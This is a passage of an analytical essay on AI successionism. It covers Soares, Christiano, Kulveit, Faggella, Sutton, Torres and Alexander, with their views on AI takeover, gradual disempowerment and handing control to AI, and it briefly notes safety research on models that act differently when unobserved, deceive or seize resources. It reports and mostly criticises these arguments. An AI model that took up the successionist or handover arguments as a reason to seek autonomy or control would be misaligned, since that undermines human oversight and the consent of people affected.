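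In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to explain why an intelligent machine would not become cosmopolitan by itself. He imagined friendly humans meeting the drones of an alien Ant Queen. The drones would like to murder the humans and take their resources, but the humans are too powerful, so the drones offer to trade. The drones reply "that's a you thing" when the humans ask whether all sentient beings naturally respect one another.

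Soares distinguished two kinds of human desire. He likes vanilla ice cream, and he also wants everyone else to have ice cream they enjoy, including aliens with alien tastes. The second desire is about others, but it is still his own. He wanted AI to share his concern for others, though not his taste for vanilla, and he thought it would do so only if someone worked out how to instill that concern.

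He told another story for readers who are comforted by the idea that an AI's goals would at least be complicated. A program trained to predict text becomes superintelligent, burns every living thing for fuel and builds galaxies full of puppet shows. No two puppets say the same thing, so the shows are highly complex, but nobody watches them. The AI never had feelings and has long since had itself dismantled. Goertzel had defined growth as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns, so the puppet shows would count as a great deal of growth. They would still fail his full principle, which also requires joy and choice.

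Soares would count a future of weird artificial minds having weird fun as a win, even if no humans were doing human things. In an earlier post, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, he hoped people would build silicon minds with different wants and joys to be their friends and partners. He also wanted humanity's children to have values that would astonish him. He therefore expected a good successor to want many things we don't, but to be conscious and care about other conscious beings. He hoped humans would be there too, but thought the future could be valuable without them.

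The parables show that a mind could be intelligent and complicated without caring about anybody, as the orthogonality thesis implies, but not that real AI systems are likely to turn out this way. Soares openly declined to argue that they are, and said he only wanted to stop people from mistaking his position for a preference for carbon-based life.

### A good successor that nobody aligned

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, asked in a 2018 post when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He called an AI "aligned" if it tries to do what the people it serves want. An AI that pursued its own projects would be unaligned in this sense, but it could still have excellent values. Such an AI differs from the unaligned successors Yudkowsky feared, whose goals are unrelated or opposed to human values.

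Christiano offered a thought experiment that he called implausible. In it, we simulate the Earth on a computer and let evolution run, restarting it until it produces an intelligent species with a civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, we show its members the real world and give them control of it, which makes them our successors. They would run on computers, so they could think much faster than we do and would be safe from ecological disaster. Christiano also thought they would find it easier to align any AI they built.

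Christiano found the golden rule very compelling, and it gave him another reason to consider handing control to simulated people who might not care about the same things as we do. We might test whether they are nice, meaning that in our position they too would hand control to decent strangers rather than risk extinction. If many civilisations followed this policy, each would sometimes benefit from another's generosity. But the policy has to exclude civilisations that would hand control to anyone, since giving them control amounts to giving it to a random stranger. Another participant in the discussion doubted that we understand alien societies well enough to run such a test, and suggested that it might be about as hard as alignment itself.

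Christiano did not recommend the plan. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay about his post that a human author wrote with help from several GPT models, reports that he still preferred aligned AI and saw a good unaligned successor as a fallback. Suppose an attempt to build aligned AI has a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything of value. Handing over to a reliable unaligned successor is then better only if its future would be worth more than 90 per cent as much as an aligned AI's. This calculation leaves out what people now alive would lose in the handover, and it assumes that the successor really is reliable.

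A reader objected that if we would willingly give the universe to the simulated civilisation, we must be hoping that it shares enough of our values. On this view, a valuable unaligned AI is just one that ended up aligned without anyone designing it to be. This is correct if alignment means having good values, but Christiano used the word differently. His golden rule also gives us a reason to hand over our part of the universe based on what beings like these strangers would do for beings like us elsewhere, whether or not we like what the strangers would do here. He was weakly inclined to think this kind of good successor was more important.

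Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky about value that arises by accident. An AI might want to create some type of object, and the objects might turn out to be conscious and happy. Christiano thought this would probably produce little moral value compared with what was possible, because nothing would be trying to make the objects' lives good.

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, thought that people were too pessimistic because they pictured paperclip maximisers and assumed that AIs would have alien or random preferences unless someone made extraordinary efforts to prevent it. He based this explanation partly on his own Twitter poll, which is weak evidence about why people are pessimistic and doesn't show whether they are wrong. But the assumption he identified is important, because Yudkowsky's page compares good futures with those of agents that have *random* goals,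 whereas companies train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing. Such training might give a system some human concerns. It might also teach the system to describe those concerns without having them, a possibility Soares raises by making the villain of his second parable a text predictor.

### Would humans survive?

In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano suggested that an AI that doesn't share our values might still leave us alone. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, but he objected to the idea that AI would care so little about humans that it would kill everyone. Humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can't do anything for them in return. An AI might too, and slight concern could be enough, because sparing us would take so little of its resources. The participants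 called such slight concern "pico-pseudokindness", where "pico" means a trillionth. If an AI controlled 10²⁰ stars and left humanity a trillionth of them, we would have 100 million.

Soares doubted that humans are kind in this way. He would rather spend five dollars helping fish develop until they learned the meaning of friendship than spend it satisfying the preferences of all fish. An AI that cared about us in the same way might turn us into something we would hate to become. Christiano replied that ordinary people would try something else if they found that the creatures they were helping disliked the help. He suspected that only some utilitarians would continue.

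They also disagreed about how much we can infer from the human example. As Christiano understood Yudkowsky's argument, human kindness depends on many accidents of our history, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Aliens might therefore have a 5 per cent chance of being nice, and machine-learning systems almost none. Christiano replied that these accidents are a reason to infer little from the human case, but don't make kindness rare. Our only example of an intelligent species cares a little about the weak, so he did not think anyone could be nearly certain that AI would not.

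Another commenter said they loathed factory farming and would have spent much of their own resources to end it, but would not mind a future without chickens. This kind of concern protects living individuals without preserving their species. Someone else asked why an AI with a trace of respect for the weak should not also have a trace of cruelty. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about us in ways we would hate, and said he was disputing only the claim that it would be completely indifferent.

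Even if he is right about indifference, people could survive with 100 million stars while puppet shows filled the rest. Christiano seems to have seen this, since he called an AI takeover a serious, irreversible decision that was likely to be a mistake even if it didn't kill billions. He treats survival and a good succession as separate questions, as they were in case B, where machines carry on human values after everyone has died.

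### Who may give the future away?

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit focused less on the successors' values than on why people might come to believe that AI should replace humanity. People who build AI know the arguments that it may be dangerous, but they also want to see themselves as heroes. Others grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete. A story in which replacement is noble or inevitable relieves both kinds of discomfort, so he expected such stories to spread whether or not they were true. He listed Moravec's description of machines as "mind children" as one of the existing ideas such stories could draw on.

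Kulveit's explanation fits Yudkowsky's early views only in part. In 1998 Yudkowsky distrusted comforting beliefs, and accepted that superintelligence might destroy us partly because he didn't want it to be true. But he also thought he was serving the ultimate good, which gave him a heroic role. The psychological benefits of a belief don't make it false. Kulveit knew this and argued against successionism separately, in an appendix.

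There Kulveit allowed that "some future version of humanity" might want to hand over to AI, but he thought people should first become much smarter and wiser, both individually and together. If humanity then chose a handover after reflection, that would be very different from losing control to competition. For Kulveit, a non-biological successor can therefore be legitimate, but only if this wiser humanity agrees to it. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he thought that in practice anyone who tried to replace humanity now would have to use force or trickery.

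Kulveit's most demanding argument was that people alive today have no right to make extinction-level decisions for everyone who might live later, or against the wishes of the generations who struggled to get us here. Minsky also felt an obligation to the past, but thought mind-children could fulfill it. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that humanity would give meaning to its dead ancestors by dying to create something greater. Our ancestors left no instructions about AI, though most of them would presumably have been appalled. The consent of people alive today is a firmer basis for Kulveit's argument, because they can still be asked.

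*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humanity might also lose control of the future without choosing to. As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) summarises it, the economy, culture and states could each stop serving human preferences because of the incentives they face. These institutions now need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less incentive to serve people, who eventually can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". By this standard, people would suffer a loss even if the machines that replaced them were conscious and happy. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends measuring disempowerment, limiting AI's influence and strengthening that of humans.

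Consent may not help much if culture changes too. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, whose title refers to a prophecy that led many Xhosa people in nineteenth-century South Africa to kill their cattle, predicts that disempowerment "will probably feel fine", and that people will develop a culture that justifies giving the future to AI and calls this moral progress. If so, a vote held afterwards would be little evidence that the change was good. Kulveit's requirement that humanity become wiser first is meant to prevent this, but people who had merely become more compliant might also believe they were wiser.

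By 2026 some people working on AI safety considered a voluntary handover to AI one of the better outcomes. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found after three weeks in San Francisco that this view was common there. One person building AI at a large laboratory told her that he would not choose permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and feared extinction more. She also discussed an essay by Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI and rationality, that describes several kinds of handover. In the one he seemed to favour, people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo called *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of handover.

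Alexander's proposal resembles Yudkowsky's old willingness to "default to the opinions of superintelligence", but Alexander would hand over control only after people had checked that the machine was aligned. His proposal therefore depends on the machine closely sharing human values, and people would survive under its care. Teslo could not see what part the consent of most of humanity played in this, or what democracy would mean afterwards. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition would at least have started from what everyone wanted. Teslo also doubted that anyone could verify an AI's benevolence.

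Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals whose outcome is not already certain and to achieve those goals reliably. By this definition, people could lose control even to a perfectly kind AI. It might ensure that everyone gets what they need, but if it also decided where civilisation was heading, people would no longer set the larger goals. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree, so people might still set smaller goals, such as planting a garden or choosing a spouse. Whether this would be enough depends partly on what people value, and More, who listed autonomy among the Extropian values, would probably have said no.

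In 1998 Bostrom wanted to give superintelligence a moral system that placed great value on human survival. In a 2024 paper he considered the possibility that powerful beings elsewhere already share certain norms, and suggested building a superintelligence that would be a good citizen among them. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an analysis from early 2026, notes that this kind of alignment is not limited to preserving parochial human values. An AI could respect the cosmic norms and still protect humans, but Bostrom now had a reason to let those norms sometimes outweigh what humans want. Nobody knows what the norms are, or whether anyone exists to hold them, so they are hard to use as a test for successors.

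Consent also matters when the successors' values are acceptable. A commenter on the essay *Alignment and succession* suggests replacing every human with a copy of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus, as an example of succession that doesn't maximise anything. The usual warnings about paperclip maximisers don't apply to this proposal, and a defender could say that the model had absorbed many human values. Kulveit could object without disputing this, because nearly everyone would refuse to be replaced.

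### Tracing the inheritance

Some of this descends directly from the transhumanists. Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* named transhumanism and Extropianism as its heritage. His Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Anders Sandberg, another regular of the extropians list, worked there for many years. Soares published his 2023 post on the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong, which began with Yudkowsky's posts. At the end, he referred readers to Yudkowsky's essays on the nature of morality. He also joked that the humans in his parable needed the lesson, whereas transhumans "already know my argument".

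These are connections between people and institutions, and a person can join a movement and later reject its ideas. The table compares some ideas and the evidence that alignment writers took each from transhumanism.

| Idea in alignment writing | Earlier version | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| A good successor need not be biological | Moravec, More, Bostrom | Documented. Yudkowsky discussed it on the extropians list, and Soares cites Yudkowsky. |
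| Great intelligence doesn't ensure good goals | Bostrom's objection to Yudkowsky in 1998 | Contact documented, influence inferred. Yudkowsky answered the objection, but later credited his change of mind to his own thinking about optimisation. |
| People's real values are what they would want on reflection | More's desire-changing pill, Bostrom's use of David Lewis | Resemblance. Philosophers already had several such theories. |
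| Intelligent machines are our children | Moravec, Minsky | Documented. Kulveit quotes Moravec in order to criticise him. |
| Nobody should impose a successor on the unwilling | The Extropians' opposition to coercion | Resemblance. Most liberals would agree. |

The documented links to transhumanism are strongest for the rejection of the biological test, but even there transhumanism was not the only influence. Yudkowsky credited science fiction for his generation's sympathy with aliens and robots, and the humans in Soares's parable grew up on books like Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game*, in which aliens stop killing people once they realise that individual humans are sentient. Many Extropians had read science fiction too, so alignment researchers may have learned the idea from them, or both groups may have learned it from science fiction.

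### Ancestors outside transhumanism

Researchers could also arrive at the alignment problem without thinking about posthumans. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that if we use a machine whose operation we can't effectively interrupt, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. He worried about machines that act faster than people can correct them. Unlike Moravec, who asked who would inherit the world, Wiener asked how the people using a machine could avoid getting something they hadn't meant to ask for. In 1965 I. J. Good, whose intelligence explosion became part of the idea of the Singularity, called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

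Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came to the subject through work on how machines learn. In 1998, while Yudkowsky was arguing that programmers should not give a superintelligence any particular set of answers, Russell proposed that a machine could infer what an agent wants by watching the agent's behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a score for each outcome and works out how to act, while in inverse reinforcement learning, as Russell's approach is known, it sees the actions and works out the score. If a woman always takes the longer road home past the river, the system might conclude that she likes the river, although she may only be avoiding a dangerous junction.

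Russell applied similar ideas to advanced AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). Chin and colleagues describe him as arguing that the central challenge is aligning machines' objectives with human values, rather than intelligence itself. He wanted machines to remain uncertain about what people prefer and to keep learning from them. Such a machine has a reason to let someone switch it off, since the attempt suggests that it has misunderstood something. Russell did not need a theory of posthumanity to argue this. His line of thought began separately from Bostrom's, but the two were no longer completely separate by the time of *Human Compatible*, which discusses Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence.

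Much current work on machine learning safety also involves no position on succession. According to Chin and colleagues' review, AI companies' safety policies cover issues such as systems that can detect when they are being tested, or that behave differently when there are signs that nobody is watching. xAI measures deception and sycophancy. Other researchers look for attempts by systems to acquire resources without permission. Someone who wants humans to stay biological forever has as much reason to care about these results as someone who hopes to be uploaded.

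Bell and Taillandier (2024) note in *Cosmos-Politanism* that creating artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI and DeepMind now pursue, is a long-standing transhumanist aim. An engineer who measures sycophancy at one of these companies may therefore owe her job to transhumanists without sharing their views.

### What historians have found

Bell and Taillandier, who used the archive of the extropians list among other sources, call transhumanism an ideological constellation that borrows from existing political traditions and changes their central concepts. They do not find a single doctrine that passed from one generation to the next. They begin after the First World War with Bernal and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, both socialists who wanted scientific planning. After 1945, liberal and libertarian versions gradually replaced the socialist ones, and the centre of the movement shifted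 from Britain to the United States. By the 1990s the movement had divided again, between the Extropians, who rejected state authority, and those like Bostrom who wanted states and markets to govern technology worldwide.

Most of these people nevertheless expected more from re-engineering human nature than from better institutions, and gave scientific or economic elites a leading role in setting humanity's priorities. They also wanted humanity or posthumanity to expand into space, and put its interests as a whole before those of nations.

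Alignment writers share some of these habits. Yudkowsky and Soares look for safety mostly in a machine's goals, as the transhumanists had looked for progress in what humans could become, and they rely less on institutions in their arguments. If experts certified a machine and then let it arrange the world, the handover would give an elite about as much power as anyone has ever had. These are only resemblances, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and his co-authors, is an exception because it is mainly about how institutions might fail people.

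In her 2021 article on stories of the Singularity, Taillandier divided transhumanist futures into three kinds. In Promethean futures, free individuals remake themselves with technology. Spontaneous futures rely on the market's ability to organise knowledge. In scalar futures, the agent of history is a rational sum of individual interests over the long term. More's Principles contain elements of the first two, while Bostrom's rule of minimising existential risk for the sake of humanity as a whole seems to belong to the third. Taillandier traces all three to arguments about the future of liberalism after the Second World War.

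In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, also from 2021, Taillandier traces a shift from utopian visions of the posthuman to warnings of catastrophe. The visions she discusses are libertarian, liberal and conservative, and they include a wish to prevent existential risks so that intelligence and civilisation can last. People who would welcome silicon minds among the stars can be called conservative because they want to preserve something, even if it is neither the human body nor present society.

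Other accounts make the inheritance look more direct. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a dream in which technology extends life and frees the mind from its material body. People may have heard it from Moravec and Kurzweil or from "their more contemporary emissaries". The word "emissaries" implies that these later figures got the dream from Moravec and Kurzweil, but people can hope to escape death without having read either author.

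Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, made the strongest claim of continuity. In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) called effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, a Trojan horse for transhumanism. She meant especially longtermism, the movement's concern for the enormous number of people who may live in the future. In her account, transhumanists realised that their optimism about technology put people off, so they kept promoting the same technologies and changed only the justification, which now stressed safety.

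Some of Gleiberman's evidence is very good. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told donors that the Singularity was the most effective way to bring "the largest possible amount of real good" to the greatest number of people. This is recognisably the reasoning of effective altruists, whose movement was not named until several years later. In the same year the transhumanist James Hughes advised transhumanists to shed their anarcho-capitalist image and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed. Gleiberman also lists changes of vocabulary, such as from "Friendly AI" to "AI safety" and from "Singularity" to "intelligence explosion", and people do sometimes rename an idea to make it respectable.

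Gleiberman gives a central place to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom calculated that colonising our part of the universe one second earlier would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He still concluded that utilitarians should above all reduce existential risk, rather than hurry, because a delay loses only some of the possible future lives and extinction loses all of them. Gleiberman noticed that the paper treats the technologies as both necessary and dangerous. A wish to prevent disaster can therefore come from a transhumanist hope about what a successful future would contain.

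But the dates count against the idea that concern about safety was mainly a change of presentation, since that concern came before Hughes's advice. Bostrom asked for strong moral drives in superintelligence in December 1998, on a mailing list where most people needed no persuading about transhumanism. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, and by then Bostrom had drafted part of his argument about posthuman evolution. Yudkowsky had changed his views as well as his vocabulary, and no longer thought it immoral to make a superintelligence protect humans.

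Gleiberman is also only partly right that these writers kept promoting the technologies they warned about. In the title of his earlier post, Soares called superintelligent AI necessary for an amazing future. But he and Yudkowsky called for an international halt to the race to build it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

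## Do shared values tell a descendant from a replacement?

Under the values criterion, uploaded people and machines with human values would continue humanity, while more capable machines with unrelated goals would only replace it. AI successionists, who think AI should or may rightly replace humanity even without sharing its values, consider this test too strict. The philosopher Émile Torres worries instead that posthumans who shared our values could still bring the human species to an end. Robin Hanson's view that AIs are our descendants raises another difficulty. Our great-grandchildren's values will differ from ours too, so the test may not distinguish AIs from human descendants.

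### What successionists ask for instead

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, who researches the AI market, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to take our place. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella called him brave and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

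Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He thought consciousness might be the most precious thing in the universe, but that humans might not be its best carriers. If AI could spread it much further, and experience bliss and forms of moral value that we could never dream of, he thought we should consider letting it. At another symposium, in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, he asked for a mind so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". The Center for Genetics and Society republished part of a report on that event.

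Faggella's standard is closer to the values criterion than he suggests. Humans already care about bliss, wisdom and moral value, and the word "gladly" makes human approval part of the definition. A mind that turned the galaxy into paperclips would not qualify. Consciousness alone would be a much weaker condition, because a civilisation of machines in constant agony would meet it. To exclude such a civilisation, Faggella has to say which experiences are worth having, and he can only draw on values he already holds.

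It is also hard to tell whether a machine is conscious. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander noted that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them. Another trait he thought might make AIs acceptable successors was individuality, since he would be more willing to accept many distinct AIs than a hive mind. He also considered art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these come with almost any goal, but others may not. Even a paperclip maximiser, for example, would study physics to build better paperclip machines. His list mixes capacities, such as the ability to do physics, with values, such as wanting to understand things for their own sake.

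Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism in 2022, comes closer to judging successors by their capacities alone. Samuel reports that Verdon has faith in the universe's drive towards increasingly intelligent systems, and wants people to help it by developing advanced AI as fast as possible, even if this harms humanity. By contrast, More at least wanted life-promoting values to guide the evolution of intelligent life. A tendency in the universe also gives nobody a reason to help it along: the universe tends towards disorder too, but the Extropians named themselves after the opposite of disorder.

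Verdon has also written that his movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Soares could say the same, since he would welcome silicon minds as friends. Verdon is a successionist because he is willing to sacrifice humanity, not because he is indifferent to substrate.

### Children who learn for themselves

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, relies more on lineage. Taproot Edmonton's *The Pulse* (2023) reports that he described AI agents as created from humanity, like a child, rather than against it. He said they might teach us something fundamental, as our grown children might. He considered fears of extinction unfounded and expected mostly good outcomes. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a discussion in Toronto that year that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents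 autonomy.

In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton called AI the "inevitable next big step" in the development of the universe and wanted people to embrace it with courage and pride. Much like the Extropians, he opposed centralised control based on fear and preferred decentralised cooperation. If the step is inevitable, however, it will happen whether or not anyone is proud of it. People might still influence which AIs succeed them, but Sutton's comparison with children, like Moravec's, doesn't help them choose.

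Other successionists regard AIs as family because they learn from human writing. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he was "okay with" humanity's disappearance because AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Ginevra Lily Davis develops this idea in Arena's *The Silicon Man*. She does not expect superintelligent AIs to be alien minds, because today's models learn from trillions of fragments of human writing, including Wikipedia, novels, textbooks and Reddit threads. Her prediction depends on training methods not changing too much before superintelligence arrives.

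In the same abstract, Sutton predicted that future AI would learn from its own experience instead of human data, and would be much more powerful as a result. If he is right, the inheritance that Davis describes may shrink as the machines become more capable. Moravec, by contrast, expected his early robots to learn everything from us. Engineers could still choose the rewards for a machine that learned from experience, and might pass on human values that way, but they would have to do so deliberately.

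Davis also revives the old argument for deferring to greater intelligence. She thinks our species may have the purpose of building superintelligence, in the same sense that a finch's curved beak is for cracking hard nuts even though nobody designed it. She considers an objection based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which people learn that aliens bred them for food. This would explain why humans exist and what they are for, but hardly anyone would accept it as the meaning of life.

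Davis replies that people want a meaning cosmic in scale, relevant to their daily lives and morally good, and that building superintelligence can satisfy all three wishes. It would affect the whole universe, and the machines would learn from what ordinary people had written. The moral part is more of a gamble, since it rests on her hope that greater minds will be better able than we are to find whatever meaning the universe contains. Yudkowsky's 1996 Interim Meaning of Life was nearly the same, but he later rejected its assumption that a mind that discovered the good would act on it.

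She accepts that superintelligent AIs might destroy human civilisation out of indifference, as people raze ant colonies to build houses. But a mind indifferent to us may be as indifferent to the meaning of life. Davis also compares humanity to immigrants at Ellis Island, who left their old cultures behind hoping to give their children a better life. Those immigrants, however, had human children who could enjoy that life.

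Her essay takes its central image from Elon Musk. A bootloader is a small program that prepares a computer to run its main program and then stops. In 2014 Musk hoped that we were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and by 2025 he thought it increasingly appeared that we were. In October 2026 he described the outcome he had hoped to avoid as a success, calling the propagation of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took him to mean that AI should replace our species. Musk did not quite say this. Davis explains that a computer need not delete its bootloader, so he may have imagined humans who survive without much influence.

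In 2015 Musk disagreed with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought we should let digital minds take over and accused Musk of "speciesism". The charge is fair against someone who rejects AIs for being made of silicon, but not against someone who objects to what particular AIs would do with the universe and would object to a human tyrant for the same reasons.

Successionists argue more convincingly that AIs could become our moral superiors, so aligning them with human values would hold them back. Many human values have been wrong before. But the values criterion already allows for improvement, because it includes what people would care about on reflection. Someone who accepted it could welcome a machine that had noticed a cruelty we overlook, provided we would agree once we understood.

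A successionist can still ask why human reflection should be the standard. Samuel answers that value "is always value to someone", and that we are valuable to us. This shows that we have no duty to step aside for the sake of a universe to which neither outcome matters. But it isn't enough to defend human priority, because a conscious AI would be someone too, and its life could be valuable to it. Its interests would give us a reason to treat it well, but not to give it everything.

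It is unclear how many people hold successionist views. Samuel writes that this is "not a fringe view", and saw people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the symposium. She adds that the investor Marc Andreessen listed effective accelerationists among his "patron saints", and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". Altman's remark reads more like a boast about speed than an endorsement of human extinction, and people can attend a symposium out of curiosity. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better took our place, but thinks the position is neither popular nor common.

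### Would aligned posthumans end the species too?

Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the attention to successionists distracts from a wider problem. Successionists, Torres says, want to build from scratch autonomous machines that would displace us like an invasive species on an island. Most transhumanists instead want posthumans to be transformed humans, who would upload their minds and join an aligned superintelligence. Torres calls both positions pro-extinctionist because the biological species would disappear either way.

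Torres separates both from the coexistence view, which is that posthumans should exist but ordinary humans should live on beside them. The values criterion ignores these distinctions. Uploaded people and newly built machines both meet it if they have human values, whether or not any unmodified humans remain. A person might reasonably care about both distinctions.

Samuel's article is less misleading than Torres suggests, since she distinguished several positions among the people she met. Some were transhumanists who wanted to keep a version of humanity going, while others wanted descendants that would move beyond humanity altogether. A biologist proposed to let AI work out how to merge with humans and then "take it off the leash", so that it would control its own evolution and ours. He said that only a select group of people would make the transition, so his future would exclude most people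 even though he wasn't asking for machines to displace us from outside.

Torres considers it totally implausible that humans and posthumans would coexist. In a world run by posthumans, Torres argues, humans would be technologically, scientifically, economically and politically obsolete, but would still use finite resources that posthumans could put to other purposes. Torres therefore asks why posthumans would keep us around.

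Posthumans might spare us because they cared about us. People look after grandparents who stopped earning money long ago, and beings who shared human values would presumably care for us in the same way. Sparing us would also take very few of their resources, as Christiano pointed out about AIs. Torres's question is harder to answer if posthumans compete with one another, but this is the problem Bostrom raised about selection against human values, and it threatens kindness among the posthumans as well as our survival.

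### Are these people pro-extinctionists?

Torres supports the charge with readings of several well-known people, some better than others. The reading of Altman is largely fair. Torres says Altman considers merging with machines the only way humans can survive superintelligence. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Altman wrote that we can either be the biological bootloader and fade away, or "figure out what a successful merge looks like". He has also said that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and signed up with a company that plans to do this after his death. But he presented being the bootloader as a fate to avoid, and has since written that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". His wish to upload himself is also weak evidence of what he wants for people who would refuse.

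The evidence about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is weaker. In the passage Torres quotes, Amodei says that medical progress might greatly lengthen human life and perhaps raise human intelligence, and that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres reports that Amodei also mentions risks. Torres's own explanation, which does not appear in the quoted words, is that we must overcome these risks because transcendence is the ultimate goal. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

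Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as asking whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways", and takes this to mean that there may be ethical reasons to get rid of us. That reading would fit Yudkowsky's views in 1998, but not his later ones, when he expected people to be able to opt out of the Singularity and based his extrapolated volition on everyone alive. But *Cosmopolitan value* leaves open whether people alive today have to survive, so Torres has some reason to question him about it.

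Torres's reading of Alexander conflicts most directly with what the author himself wrote. Torres takes Alexander to be a pro-extinctionist of the same kind as Yudkowsky, and quotes his complaint that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave us in a "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Bostrom had also classed permanent stagnation as an existential disaster, but neither Alexander nor Bostrom was saying that the species should end. In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander describes successionism as the belief that AIs should take over while killing humans or "steamrolling over their interests", and calls this very bad. He defends only what he calls handoverism, the view that humans should put their own interests first but may serve them best by placing aligned AIs in positions of control.

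Torres could answer that people do not always see where their ideas lead. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects to this way of arguing. TESCREAL is Torres's label for a group of movements including transhumanism, Extropianism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Asterisk, Torres's main argument that the group is dangerous depends on its members' fondness for wild thought experiments and what these might imply. It is fair to judge a theory by its implications, but someone who has explicitly rejected an implication does not believe it.

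### What consent adds

Suppose that in the year 2500 no biological humans remain and the posthumans share our values. In one history, everybody who became posthuman chose to. People who preferred an ordinary life had land, schools and doctors of their own, and the last of them died of old age after their children had chosen to become posthuman. In another, a government forced everyone to upload. In a third, nobody used force, but employers stopped hiring people without implants and landlords stopped renting to them, until anyone who refused implants was destitute.

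In all three histories, the species ends and the posthumans hold the same values. Yet most people would object far more to the second history than to the first. In the first, no one lost their life or had a choice taken away, so anyone who mourns the species has to explain whom its end harmed and how. The third is harder to classify because each employer and landlord acted freely, as the Extropians would have wanted, but the people who gave in had no tolerable alternative. Requiring consent protects such people only if somebody keeps a tolerable alternative available, and the posthumans would have to give something up for that.

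Torres doubts that people would volunteer, writing that of the about 8.3 billion people on Earth, about 8.3 billion do not want superintelligence or any other digital posthumanity to take over. The figure is rhetorical, but Samuel also thinks that most people are "definitely not okay" with the successionists' plans, and both are probably right about the opposition. If so, requiring consent would leave nearly everyone as they are. Their opposition is a strong reason not to impose posthumanity on them, but it does not count against letting a minority choose it for themselves. Even in Torres's hostile summary of Alexander's vision, the superintelligence transforms "those who want to be transformed".

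Consenting once may not be enough if people can't later withdraw their consent. In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander set out five forms of handover, from weakest to strongest. In the weakest, elected humans govern, but the AIs that replace soldiers are loyal to democracy rather than to any person. He argued that tyrants now need workers and soldiers, who can refuse to obey, and that powerful AI would remove this protection unless the AIs would also refuse. In another form, an AI runs for president. In a third, which he called a "Parliament Of Angels", each person has an AI delegate that votes as they would if they were smarter and better informed, and each person can overrule their delegate at any time.

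Alexander defended all this by comparing the state to a service provider. If robots collected the rubbish better than people do, we would let them, and he saw no reason to treat legislators differently. But customers can usually dismiss a provider who disappoints them. People could do this in the parliament version, and perhaps at the next election under an AI president. In the strongest version, they ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, and they might have no way to withdraw the request.

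People's continued ability to choose matters even if the AI is kind. Teslo objects that in the happier scenarios humanity is comfortably looked after but no longer decides the direction of its civilisation. She also sees no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once machines did the work. A defender of handover could reply that people would be free to do whatever they enjoyed, but this overlooks those who value being needed or who want their arguments about the future to affect it.

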